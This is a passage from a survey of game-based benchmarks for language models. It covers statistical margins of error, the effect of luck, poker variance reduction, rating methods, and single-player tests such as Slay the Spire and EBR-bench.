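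Pig is also a poor substitute for backgammon. On each turn, a player rolls a die as often as they like and adds up the results, but a 1 ends the turn and wipes out everything gained in it. Suppose the player has *t* points so far this turn. One more roll loses all *t* with probability 1/6 and otherwise adds between 2 and 6, so the average change is

(2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6)/6 − t/6 = (20 − t)/6.

In Pig, rolling again raises the expected turn total below 20 points and lowers it above 20. A player can score well by stopping at 20 every time, without looking at the opponent's score. That score matters late in the game, when a player about to lose should take bigger risks, but neither player can block the other or capture anything. A model could therefore play Pig well without being able to weigh both the possible rolls and the replies each move would allow, as backgammon requires.

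Researchers may not use Pig even when a suite includes it. *Skill Issue* (2026), which studies whether models play equally well in different languages, had three models play 518,400 games against themselves in TextArena. They played Tic-Tac-Toe, Nim, a simplified version of the board game Tak, Colonel Blotto, Kuhn poker and the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. None of these six combines dice with open information.

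### Two claims about what earlier suites left out

Papers that introduce a new suite usually describe what earlier suites left out. GTBench included Pig, a dice game in which players race to a target score, two years before Jain and Kumar wrote that stochastic race games "remain unexamined", so their general statement is wrong. They also make a narrower claim, that no benchmark had a game combining dice, open information, several players and several pieces per player. Pig doesn't contradict that claim, because its players have no pieces.

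LudoBench's comparison table helps explain how the paper could have missed Pig. The table is meant to compare LudoBench with existing benchmarks for language models, but it has one column each for chess, Go, poker and Diplomacy. The chess and Go columns cite Deep Blue and AlphaGo, which are game-playing programs, not benchmarks. Comparing LudoBench with the task lists of other suites would have been more likely to turn up Pig.

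Ricci writes that GameBench and GTBench "still mostly probe full-observable, turn-based games". This is just about defensible for GTBench, since Duan and colleagues label six of its ten games as having complete information. But one of the six is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where players choose without seeing each other's choice, and counting that as hidden information makes the split five to five. GameBench's labels support Ricci, as they mark only three of its nine games as hiding information, but Codenames and Pit also hide information, which brings the total to at least five. Age of LLM is new in combining a partly hidden map, military units and open-ended diplomacy. Hidden information was already common in both older suites, though, and GTBench's negotiation game combines private valuations with messages between the players.

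### Scoring games by the skills they need

To show more systematically what a suite covers, Plomecka and colleagues propose rating each game from 0 to 5 on six skills: planning ahead, short-term tactics, spatial reasoning, reasoning about uncertainty, reading other players, and using language. Fifteen AI researchers who specialize in games or play them as enthusiasts supplied the ratings. None of them co-wrote the paper, and each rated only the games they knew. The table shows the average ratings for six of the ten games, rounded to one decimal place.

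| Game | Planning | Tactics | Spatial | Uncertainty | Other players | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4.9 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Lines of Action | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Dark Hex | 4.3 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Poker | 2.9 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| Bargaining | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| Word Association | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.6 |

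The suite has only one game that depends heavily on language, Word Association; every other game scores below 1.2 for language. It also has only one game, Dark Hex, that scores above 4 for planning and above 3 for uncertainty.

Plomecka and colleagues also use the ratings to build a profile of each model. For each skill, they take how far the model is ahead of or behind the others in each game, multiply it by the game's rating for that skill, and average the results across the games it played. Doing well at chess therefore raises a model's planning score a lot and its language score hardly at all. They then rescale each skill so that the lowest-scoring model gets 0 and the highest gets 1. These scores only compare the models with each other, so a model can get a 1 for planning without planning well by any outside standard.

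The ratings are more reliable for some games than for others. All 15 raters scored chess and poker, but only four scored Dark Hex, and only three scored Lines of Action and the Coin Game. Agreement between raters was 0.745 overall but 0.34 for Dark Hex, the game that seems to fill the gap between planning and uncertainty. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Raters gave Lines of Action an average uncertainty score of 1.0, although it has no chance moves and both players can see the whole board.

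The six skills are also less separate than they look. Across the ten games, the ratings for planning and tactics have a correlation of about 0.92, as do the ratings for uncertainty and reading other players. Games in this suite with a lot of uncertainty tend to be about what another player knows or intends, so it is hard to tell from the profiles whether a model struggles with probabilities or with reading other players. A dice game with open information would help separate the two, because players face uncertainty but have no hidden information to guess.

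However, the scoring system might not show that such a game is missing. Its definition of uncertainty covers both hidden facts and random outcomes, but raters are supposed to give a 0 when "both players observe everything". Backgammon fits the definition because it uses dice, but it also fits the description of a 0 because both players see the whole board. Plomecka and colleagues list chance among the rule properties that guided their selection of games, but their table of those properties has no column for it.

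## How luck limits what a match result can show

Suites differ in which games they include and how often they repeat them. Over a few games, a model's win rate can be far from its long-run rate. Chance moves make this worse because they also shrink the better player's advantage.

### The margin of error in a win rate

Suppose a model wins each game with probability *p*, and no game affects the next. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, a single result has a variance of p(1 − p), and the average of *n* results has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Averages of many results follow a bell curve, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The margin of error at 95% confidence is therefore

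1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

At an even score this comes to 0.98/√n, so halving the margin takes four times as many games.

| Games | Margin at an even score | Where the number occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 points either way | AgentBench's card game |
| 40 | 15 points | Each pair of models at chess in Game Arena |
| 50 | 14 points | GTBench's matches |
| 80 | 11 points | Game Arena's limit per pair at Four in a Row and bargaining |
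| 200 | 7 points | Game Arena's limit per pair at poker, with 100 hands as one game |
| 1,000 | 3 points | |

Plomecka and colleagues set the Game Arena limits of 80 and 200. They describe these limits as operational settings and did not derive them from a target margin.

If GPT-4's score of 74.5 in AgentBench's card game were a win rate over 20 games, its margin of error would be about 19 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 55% to 94%. The score also counts damage, but the win rates consistent with it give a similar margin of 19 to 21 points. If each of the game's two versions was played 20 times, the margin drops to about 14 points.

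Comparisons between models are even less certain. When two models each play 50 games against the same program, both win rates have sampling error, so the margin of error for the difference between them is √2 times the margin for a single win rate, or about 20 percentage points.

The formula is unreliable when a model wins or loses nearly every game. If a model wins 20 games out of 20, the formula gives a margin of zero, but a player with a true win rate of 86% would also win all 20 about one time in twenty. Draws reduce the margin because each counts as half a win, in the middle of the range. If half of all games end in draws, the margin for 40 evenly matched games shrinks from 15 points to 11.

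A bigger worry is that the games may not be independent. In a game without chance moves, two players who rarely vary their choices can play nearly the same game many times, and fifty near-copies give much less information than fifty different games. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues noticed that their models all favoured the same chess opening, the Sicilian Defence. They ran a second tournament in which each game started from one of 20 popular openings, and the ranking hardly changed.

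### When chance settles most games

A simple model shows what luck does to a win rate. Suppose a coin flip settles a share *L* of all games, and the better player wins 90% of the rest. That player's overall win rate is

0.5L + 0.9(1 − L).

If *L* is 80%, this comes to 0.40 + 0.18, or 58%. The player's edge over an even score shrinks from 40 percentage points to 8, or by a factor of five. Because the margin of error falls only with the square root of the number of games, detecting an edge one-fifth as large takes 25 times as many games.

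The table gives the number of games at which the margin, calculated for an even score, equals the edge.

| Games settled by a coin flip | Better player's win rate | Games needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 6 |
| 50% | 70% | 24 |
| 80% | 58% | 150 |
| 90% | 54% | 600 |

Even these numbers understate how many games are needed. In a series of 150 games, a player with a true win rate of 58% has only about an even chance of scoring above 58%, the level needed to establish who is better. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 300 games.

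Luck also limits how high a win rate can go. If the coin decides 80% of games, a flawless player who wins all the others will still finish on 60%. A score of 58% is therefore close to the best possible in this game, while in chess it would be only a narrow lead. Because the limit differs between games, averaging win rates across them gives most of the weight to the games with the least luck.

### Perfect play in Pig

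Real games often mix luck and skill, but a computer can solve Pig and give exact figures. In *Practical Play of the Dice Game Pig*, Neller and Presser (2010) looked for the simplest rule a person could use to come close to optimal play. They found a good one that requires remembering three whole numbers and doing some mental arithmetic.

Their earlier analysis of optimal play covers the even simpler rule of always stopping at 20. An optimal player beats a player who follows this rule in 58.7% of games when going first and 52.2% when going second, or about 55.5% on average if the two take turns starting.

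It takes about 320 games for the margin of error to shrink to the optimal player's average edge of 5.5 points, and about 650 for an 80% chance of detecting that edge. In a series of 50 games, the optimal player would lose more games than it won about 18% of the time. Its win rate also changes by 6.5 points depending on who starts, which is more than its average edge, so a series in which one side always goes first could easily make the weaker player look stronger.

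In the version of Pig with two dice, the best fixed stopping point is a turn total of 23. A player who always stops there wins 47.5% of games against optimal play, and distinguishing that from 50% takes about 1,500 games. Win rates in Pig can therefore reveal that a model plays badly, but the samples common in these suites are too small to distinguish perfect play from a rule that ignores the opponent's score.

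### How many hands of poker are enough

Poker results depend on how much a player wins as well as how often, so researchers usually report average winnings in big blinds per 100 hands (BB/100). The margin of error then depends on how widely the result of a single hand varies. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, measured this over a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em, with a program playing against itself. The standard deviation was 25.96 chips a hand. The big blind was 2 chips, so this is about 13 big blinds. Over *n* hands, the 95% margin in BB/100 is

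1.96 × 12.98 × 100/√n ≈ 2,544/√n.

A professional would consider 9 BB/100 a huge advantage, but even an advantage that large is hard to confirm. In 2015 the poker program Claudico lost to four professionals by slightly more than 9 BB/100 over 80,000 hands. The formula gives a margin of 9.0 for that many hands, which agrees with Burch and colleagues' description of the result as only on the edge of statistical significance. Such matches also take a lot of time. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) reports that four professionals played for 20 days to evaluate a later program, Libratus.

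Language models can play far more hands than people, but many tests have stopped early. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues put an earlier online tournament, PokerBattle, at about 3,800 hands per model, for which the formula gives a margin of 41 BB/100. For the 180,000 hands per model in Game Arena, the margin is 6 BB/100. Game Arena's published 95% intervals range from ±4 BB/100 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which folded often, to ±12 for Grok 4, which re-raised more than any other model. The amount of luck in a poker result therefore depends partly on how the players bet, so a figure measured on one program is only a rough guide to others.

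### Playing the same deal twice

In duplicate play, two players play the same deal or dice twice, swapping seats in between. Let X be the first player's result the first time and Y the same player's result after the swap. If both have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the variance of their average is

Var((X + Y)/2) = σ²(1 + ρ)/2.

The results of two unrelated deals have a correlation ρ of zero, and their average has a variance of σ²/2. In duplicate play, a player who held the aces in one game faces them in the other, so a good result in one tends to come with a bad result in the other, and ρ is negative. At ρ = −0.5, the variance is σ²/4, half that of two unrelated deals. At ρ = −1, the luck of the deal would cancel completely.

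Actual correlations are much weaker. Game Arena uses duplicate play for poker, but Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues point out that the two games in a pair soon diverge, because the models bet differently and infer different things about each other. Plomecka and colleagues found that accounting for the pairing narrows the confidence interval to 0.90 of its width for poker and 0.88 for bargaining. Since the width is proportional to √(1 + ρ), these figures imply correlations of about −0.19 and −0.22. Duplicate play therefore reduces the number of episodes needed by about a fifth, which is useful but far from removing luck. These results record only who won each episode of 100 hands, and the saving could differ if winnings were measured in chips.

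Duplicate play does not remove the randomness in a model's own sampling. In a game like backgammon, it would also become less effective as play went on, because once the positions in the two games differ, a six that helps a player in one may be useless in the other.

### Correcting for luck afterwards

A control variate is a quantity that varies with luck and has a known average, so it can be used to remove some of the noise from a result. In poker, it can be an estimate of how much each card helped. Suppose a card has a one-in-four chance of making a hand worth 6 chips and otherwise leaves it worth −2, for an average of zero. If the good card comes, the researcher subtracts 6 chips from the player's result, and if it doesn't, adds 2. These corrections also average zero, so they don't favour either player in the long run. Poor estimates of the hand's value remove less noise, but they still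 don't favour either player as long as the correction uses their true average. AIVAT, a method introduced by Burch and colleagues, makes such corrections for cards and for the random choices of any player whose strategy is known. It then averages over all the private cards that this player could have held, weighted by how likely the player was to have acted the same way with each.

In Burch and colleagues' poker test, AIVAT cut the standard deviation from 25.96 chips a hand to 8.10. The number of hands required is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so it fell by a factor of about ten.

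| True edge (BB/100) | Hands needed | Hands needed with AIVAT |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16,000 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 65,000 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 259,000 | 25,000 |
| 1 | 6.5 million | 630,000 |

As before, the margin equals the edge at these hand counts, and an 80% chance of detecting the edge takes about twice as many hands. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that the same technique worked even better when used to evaluate DeepStack, a strong poker program.

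AIVAT is hard to apply to language models because it needs the probability of every action with every possible hand. A poker program can supply these probabilities. A researcher would have to give a model that reasons before it bets the same situation many times with each possible hand to get them. Correcting only for the cards avoids this problem, but in the same test it lowered the standard deviation by just 18%.

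Evaluators can reduce the effect of luck in matches against a fixed program, because they need to know only one player's strategy. In a small poker game, Burch and colleagues tested an equilibrium player against a program that called or raised at random. They cut the standard deviation by 48% using only the random program's probabilities. The same calculation would work if a language model replaced the equilibrium player.

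### One strength score per model

Tournaments produce results for many pairs, which researchers usually combine with a Bradley–Terry model. It gives each player *i* a strength γ_i and sets the probability that *i* beats *j* at

P(i beats j) = γ_i/(γ_i + γ_j).

Elo ratings have the same form. With R = 400 log₁₀ γ, the probability becomes

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + 10^(−(R_i − R_j)/400)).

A lead of 200 points corresponds to a win rate of 76%, and a lead of 400 to 91%.

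On this scale, the compression described above appears as a narrow range of ratings. In the November version of Game Arena, the ratings of the 28 models that played poker span 439 points at poker, even though each poker result covers 100 hands, and 1,459 points at chess. Luck is probably not the only reason for the difference. The same models span only 544 points in Dark Hex, which has hidden stones but no chance moves. Guessing at hidden information may also compress results, or the models may be closer in skill at poker and Dark Hex than at chess.

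The formula uses a single number for each player's strength against every opponent. If A beats B three times for every loss, and B does the same against C, then A must beat C nine times for every loss. Suppose instead that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 80% of the time, as in a noisy version of rock-paper-scissors. Every player wins half its games overall, so the fitted strengths are equal and the model predicts 50% for every match. Each prediction is off by 30 percentage points, and collecting more games won't reduce the error.

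The ratings also depend on who else takes part. If an exact copy of B joins this group and every pair plays equally often, A wins (80 + 80 + 20)/3 = 60% of its games, both copies of B win 50%, and C wins 40%. A moves to the top and C to the bottom, although the three original players play exactly as before.

Equilibrium ratings avoid this. If two people each choose a player from the original cycle and try to pick the winner, the equilibrium is to choose A, B and C a third of the time each. If a copy of B is added, it and B share B's third. *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to chatbots that answer users' prompts, using an imaginary game with three players. A "king" and a "rebel" each choose a model, and a third player chooses a prompt. The king gains when its model gives the better answer. The rebel gains when the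 king loses, but is penalised for choosing the same model as the king. The third player gains when the prompt separates the two models. A model's rating is what the king would gain or lose by switching to it while the others kept to the equilibrium. Because such a game can have many equilibria, the method selects one using a measure of spread that counts identical options as one.

To test this, Liu and colleagues compared 17 models on 500 prompts, then added redundant copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Its Elo ranking had fallen sharply with 250 extra prompts, while its equilibrium ranking remained first even with 500. Gemini 1.5 Pro also judged the answers, so both rankings may be biased in its favour, but the contrast between the two methods doesn't depend on that.

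Equilibrium ratings do not remove luck. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues adapted the method to Werewolf by having the method's third player choose a role instead of a prompt. They worried that an ordinary equilibrium might concentrate on one role and magnify the noise in that role's results, so they chose the equilibrium that spreads its weight across as many models and roles as possible.

Luck can also produce spurious cycles. When Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues drew random samples of 1,000 Werewolf games, the comparisons among eight models contained an average of about two cycles per sample. In samples of 31,472 games, the average fell to 0.05. A cycle in a small tournament is therefore weak evidence that the single-strength assumption has failed.

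Some departures from the ranking are too large to be noise. For example, last-placed GPT-5 mini had a 65% win rate against Gemini 3 Pro Preview at poker in Game Arena. Each pair played 200 episodes, which gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. GPT-5 mini's 55% win rate against Gemini 3 Flash Preview is within that margin of 50%.

The assumption is even more doubtful when a single rating covers several games, as Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge. In the first release of their ten-game leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were only four points apart. In direct matches, Opus 5 won 54 of 68 games across checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action, but lost all eight chess games and 118 of 200 poker episodes.

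### Separating failed games from lost ones

A model can also lose because it times out or keeps making illegal moves. Suppose one model fails to finish 30% of its games and wins 60% of the others, while a second fails to finish 2% and wins 45% of the others. If their opponents never fail, the first model wins 0.70 × 0.60 = 42% of all its games and the second wins 0.98 × 0.45 = 44%, even though the first wins more of the games it finishes.

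*A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation*, from 2025, separates a language model's reliability from its ability to win valid games. One part of its statistical model predicts whether a game will end prematurely, and the other predicts a win, draw or loss if it doesn't. Both parts describe every language model and every game in terms of the same small set of skills. These skill profiles can also help predict performance on other tasks, such as solving mathematical problems.

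The framework's data come from about 38,000 TextArena matches, covering 57 models and 30 games. The models form 1,596 pairs, which makes 47,880 combinations of pair and game, more than the number of matches. Each model has on average about 44 results per game, enough for a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points. Pooling results through shared skills is a sensible response to data this thin, but the estimates for a particular model at a particular game then depend partly on how it and similar models did at other games.

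### Spending games where they are needed

The number of games needed depends on how close two players are, so giving every pair the same number is wasteful. Plomecka and colleagues' scheduler instead starts each pair with a standard target and updates it as results come in. It fits a Bradley–Terry model to one game at a time and calculates its confidence *q* that the player in front is really the stronger. Up to a *q* of 0.95 the target stays the same. Above that, the scheduler keeps a share

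1 − (20(q − 0.95))³

of it. At 0.98, for example, a target of 100 episodes falls to 78, and as *q* approaches 1 it falls to zero.

Across 39 models and ten games, the scheduler ran 147,015 episodes, 61.7% fewer than the 384,200 that equal allocation would have taken. This cut the cost from $3.81 million to $1.44 million. In the two team games, the scheduler counted every episode four times, so its statistical confidence rose too quickly. In the other eight games, it ran 61.9% fewer episodes. Pairs of models within 40 Elo points of each other used 95.6% of their allowance, while pairs at least 500 points apart used 15.5%.

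To test whether the savings reduce accuracy, Plomecka and colleagues simulated tournaments between players of known strength. Among pairs that passed the 0.95 threshold, the scheduler ranked the wrong player higher only 0.13% of the time. However, they generated the results from a Bradley–Terry model, so the test does not show what happens when the single-strength assumption fails.

A replay of real chess games is better evidence. It drew on an earlier tournament in which 18 models played 40 games per pair, or 6,120 in all. The scheduler used 1,462 of these games on average and put 98.9% of pairs in the same order as the full tournament, compared with 97.9% when the same number of games was split equally among all pairs. It also produced the same top five as the full tournament in all 200 replays, compared with 54.5% of replays under the equal split.

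The scheduler's results did not establish which model was best. In the full tournament, the top two models were 6.7 Elo points apart, with a 95% interval from −62 to +67, and the scheduler put them in the opposite order in 77.5% of the replays. A gap of 6.7 points means the better model would win about 51% of the time. If the gap is real and no games end in draws, those two models would have to play each other about 10,000 times for the margin of error to shrink to the size of the better model's edge over 50%.

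## Evidence from single-player games with chance

Chance makes results noisier, but coping with it is a skill worth testing. The simplest test is a single-player game with chance moves, where the model must plan around random events but doesn't have to predict another player's moves. Unlike a tournament rating, the score doesn't depend on who else took part. The bandit and Crafter games in SmartPlay were early examples, and newer tests use commercial games that take a person an hour or more to finish.

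In a single-player game, hidden information is often equivalent to chance. The player can't see the order of a shuffled deck, but nobody else can see it or act on it either, so the player faces the same decision as if the game picked each card at random when it is drawn.

### Slay the Spire

In the video game Slay the Spire, the player climbs a tower, choosing a route on a branching map and fighting monsters. Each fight is a card game in which the player draws a new hand every turn and spends limited energy on attacks and defences. The monsters usually show what they are about to do, so much of the uncertainty within a fight comes from the order in which cards are drawn. After most fights, the player can add one card to the deck from a random selection. Damage carries over between fights, and death ends the episode, or "run".

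The player has to consider how each choice will affect much later fights. Someone who draws five cards a turn sees each card once every two turns with a 10-card deck, but only once every four turns with a 20-card deck. A decent new card can help win the next fight but weaken the deck in later ones, because the best cards come up less often.

The research organisation Epoch AI built a benchmark called SpireClimb from this game and its 2026 sequel. The harness makes the model play as a person would, by looking at the screen and clicking. Difficulty rises in steps called Ascension levels, from 0 to 20 in the original and 0 to 10 in the sequel. At the original's hardest setting, the player must defeat an extra final boss, the Heart.

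Ou and Chen (2026) report in *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* that leading models could barely win the original Slay the Spire a few months earlier. The table shows the October 2026 results and the estimates for top human players from Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

| Game and setting | Best models' win rates | Top human players |
|---|---|---|
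| Original, Ascension 0 | GPT-6 Astra 98% | Not given |
| Original, Ascension 20 with the Heart | GPT-6.1 Sol 20%, GPT-6 Astra 17% | About 85% |
| Sequel, Ascension 10 | GPT-6 Astra 35% | About 95% |

The other models won almost no runs at the original's hardest setting. The order of the top two there is uncertain, because they are only three points apart and it would take about 1,300 runs per model to shrink the margin of error to that size. A rate of 98% at the easiest setting implies at least 40 runs, since one loss in fewer runs would bring the rate below 97.5%. If the hardest setting also had 40 runs, a win rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way. That is far too wide to rank the two models, but both would still be well behind the best people.

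A long run magnifies differences in skill. Suppose a run consists of 25 equally dangerous fights. A player who wins 20% of runs survives each fight with a probability of about 93.8% (0.2^(1/25)), while a player who wins 85% of runs survives each with a probability of about 99.4%. The difference is under six percentage points, but the weaker player is about ten times as likely to die in any given fight. Real fights vary in danger, and early choices affect later ones, so this only illustrates how errors add up.

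Bad luck can't explain most of the models' losses. *Amber Eye*, by the developer 8e9f, describes an engine that won 90 of 100 runs at the same setting, all played as the Ironclad, one of the game's characters. The engine started with almost no knowledge of the rules and learned by playing about 13.8 million games over a month on a desktop computer. It didn't know the seed, the number from which the game generates its random events, so it couldn't foresee them. It had large advantages over a language model, including a search of up to 262,000 positions per move, but its record shows that a player can win most runs with at least one character.

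Clicking errors aren't a good explanation for GPT-6 Astra's losses either, because it won 98% of the easier runs through the same kind of harness. They could still cause some losses at the hardest setting, where a mistake is more likely to lose the run.

Prior knowledge is harder to rule out. The original game is nearly a decade old, and people have written a great deal about it. Epoch AI added the sequel as a check because models have less prior knowledge of it. GPT-6 Astra's 35% on the sequel suggests that the model isn't just repeating advice about the original. However, the two percentages aren't directly comparable because the sequel's hardest setting is easier, and much of what people have written about the original also applies to the sequel.

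*AlphaDefect* (2026) reports that an earlier group of agents trained specifically for the sequel won 8.05% of 12,800 games at Ascension 10, averaged over five characters. GPT-6 Astra did much better without such training, although the version of the game may have differed. Its result is for version 0.107.1, and later changes to the cards could make the setting easier or harder. *AgenticSTS* (2026), which uses the sequel to test agents with limited memory, cites several other projects that connect language models to the game. Because harnesses differ, a win rate from one of these projects would not be directly comparable with SpireClimb's.

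### Learning from repeated play

Epoch AI also designed EBR-bench to measure whether a model gets better with practice, whereas its SpireClimb benchmark measures how well a model plays. In EBR-bench, the model repeatedly plays the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, a board game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI chose the game because it is fairly obscure, consists almost entirely of cards and needs little spatial reasoning. One playthrough covers five days in the game and takes an experienced person two to four hours. The score is the number of objectives achieved, out of 21.

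The day ends when the player's deck of 24 cards runs out. Dangers shorten the day by causing "fatigue", which removes cards from the top of the deck. If the player draws one card each round and loses *f* more to fatigue, a day lasts 24/(1 + f) rounds. This formula reproduces the figures in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026).

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
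|---|---|---|
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Expert human | 0.6 | 15 |

In that first study, published in July 2026, models played 10 or 30 times and were told that only the last fifth of their playthroughs would count. They could take notes and were encouraged to learn from mistakes. But GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 playthroughs and stayed far below the expert's 20 objectives. Newer models scored somewhat higher than models from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

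The models made poor use of their practice playthroughs. In a bandit game, trying an unfamiliar option can lose points, but here four-fifths of the playthroughs did not count towards the score. The choice of deck also matters, as the strongest might allow twice the score of the weakest. Epoch AI sorted the possible decks into 32 types and found that each model used its most common type in at least half of its practice playthroughs, and in some cases in all of them. In one 30-playthrough test, Gemini 3.1 Pro rushed through the last four practice playthroughs to reach the ones that counted.

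With a written strategy guide, the models completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, which suggested that they struggled both to work out a good strategy and to apply one they were given. A more detailed guide later had a larger effect, so the first guide was part of the problem.

The original finding rested on only one to three runs per model, each run being a full series of playthroughs. Epoch AI has since changed the method several times, as Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* records. A standard run now has eight practice playthroughs and two that count, and the model's score is the better of those two. To measure learning, Epoch AI subtracts the score the same model gets when it has only two playthroughs and no practice:

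learning score = best of two after practice − best of two without practice.

Taking the better of two results favours a model whose play is erratic. If results are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the better of two is on average 0.56σ above the mean. This bonus cancels out of the learning score as long as practice doesn't change how much the results vary.

How the harness handles memory can matter as much as practice. When the record of play grows too long, the system compacts it, replacing it with a summary. With earlier compaction, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points (2.8 objectives) higher, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. An outside auditor, Generality Labs, called the game "extremely well constructed" but argued that the setup for notes and compaction held models back. It also found that models left contradictions in their notes. Epoch AI declined to force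 models to tidy their notes because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure.

By October 2026 the results had changed. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. Small gains like these should be read cautiously because Epoch AI had by then cut its larger experiments from ten runs to five. If the standard deviation between runs is three objectives, the difference between two five-run averages has a margin of error of about 3.7 objectives.

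Ou's later analysis, *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, describes Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. The July conclusion therefore no longer holds for the best models.

Epoch AI's human data come from 13 people who completed the study, recruited through the benchmark creators' networks. Because people can't forget their practice, Epoch AI measured improvement by comparing their final two playthroughs with their first two. Participants knew that the early playthroughs didn't count, which could exaggerate their improvement, although Epoch AI saw no one take them less seriously.

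### Separating planning from seeing and remembering

A model can do badly at a single-player game because it misreads the screen, forgets what happened or plans poorly. *lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) uses modules that can be switched on and off to help distinguish these causes. The perception module helps the model read the game state, the memory module helps it keep track of earlier play, and a third supports reasoning. If a model does much better with the perception module on, poor vision was probably holding it back. SpireClimb instead gives one result covering seeing, clicking and planning.

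The six games are Super Mario Bros., Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), Tetris, 2048, Candy Crush and Ace Attorney (a courtroom detective story). Under their usual rules, chance matters in Tetris, 2048 and Candy Crush because new pieces, tiles or candies arrive at random. An average over all six games is therefore a poor measure of how well a model handles chance.

2048 comes closest to a pure test of planning under chance. The player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four board, and two equal tiles merge into one worth their sum. After each move, a new tile appears in a random empty square, a 2 with probability 90% and a 4 with probability 10%. The total on the board therefore grows by an average of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2 per move, and making the 2048 tile takes at least about 930 moves. The player sees the whole board and knows the odds, but not where the next tile will land.

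Hu and colleagues address three problems that can distort such tests. The first is brittle vision. A model that misreads the picture may look like a poor planner, and the perception module is meant to reduce this problem. The second is prompt sensitivity. Small changes in wording can change the score, so Hu and colleagues use a standard prompt-optimization procedure to limit the effect. The third is contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the answers in training. For instance, a model that had read the script of Ace Attorney could name the right piece of evidence without reasoning from the clues. Hu and colleagues also take steps to reduce contamination, while Epoch AI's approach is to pick an obscure game or a recent sequel.

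In the first version of *lmgame-Bench* (May 2025), Hu and colleagues found weaknesses across 13 models in reading game states from images, reflecting on past play, reasoning about space and time, and using long records. GPT-6 Astra's results in Slay the Spire suggest that vision has since become less of an obstacle for the best models. The same version of the paper also reports that training models on games improved their results on Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, and WebShop, the online shopping task in AgentBench. Some of what models learn from single-player games therefore carries over to other tasks, but neither Blocksworld nor WebShop has an opponent.

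### What goes untested without an opponent

None of these games adapts to a player's habits from one run to the next. In Slay the Spire, for example, the monsters attack in programmed patterns. Predictable play therefore doesn't put a model at a disadvantage.

There is a mathematical reason for this. Let Q(a) be the expected result of taking action *a* and then playing as well as possible. A player who picks each action with probability π(a) can expect

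Σ_a π(a) Q(a) ≤ max_a Q(a),

because an average can't exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it. In a Markov decision process, then, some optimal way of playing never needs to randomize. A single-player score can't reward a mixed strategy for being hard to predict, even though poker and rock-paper-scissors depend on it.

The inequality does not help against an adaptive opponent, because Q(a) then depends on how often the player chooses each action. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper scores better than random play against a program that favours rock, but it loses every round once an adaptive opponent notices and switches to scissors.

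On EBR-bench, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's page listing Benjamin Ou's work. The best human player used the card too. It let players bypass much of the fatigue management and travel planning that the benchmark was meant to test, so Epoch AI banned it in September 2026. In a two-player game, an opponent might have countered the card or started using it too, and the model would have had to respond.

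Single-player games also don't test the inference that poker requires, where a player has to judge from an opponent's past play whether a large bet means a strong hand or a bluff. A shuffled deck requires no such judgment, because nobody arranged it to mislead the player. Success at Slay the Spire is therefore good evidence of planning under chance but weak evidence about competitive play. Orak includes both Slay the Spire and games in which models face each other, so its single-player rankings can be compared with its head-to-head rankings.

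## Evidence from matches against fixed programs

The simplest way to give a model an opponent is to use a program that already plays the game. AgentBench did this with two crude programs in its card game, and later suites have used much stronger ones. The program stays the same, so researchers can compare the win rates of models tested a year apart. Interpreting a win rate is harder, because it depends on how strong the program is and how much luck the game involves. Both factors affect how to read a 2024 finding that language models fail at games of pure skill but are competitive at games of chance.

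### GTBench's search program

In most of GTBench's ten games, the fixed opponent was a program that uses Monte Carlo tree search. To choose a move, the program simulates many games from the current position, largely at random, and records who wins. It runs more simulations of moves that have done well so far and, after a set number (1,000 in GTBench), makes the move that looks best. The method needs only the rules of the game, so it works for many games.

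Duan and colleagues had each model play 50 matches per game against the program, moving first in half of them. They discarded any match with an illegal move and replayed it, so the scores describe only matches in which the model followed the rules. They reported the results as a "normalized relative advantage", or NRA:

NRA = (model's total − opponent's total) / (model's total + opponent's total).

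In a game without draws, a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, so a model that wins a share *w* of its matches has an NRA of *w* − (1 − *w*), or 2*w* − 1. An NRA of −1 means the model lost every match, and 0 means it won half.

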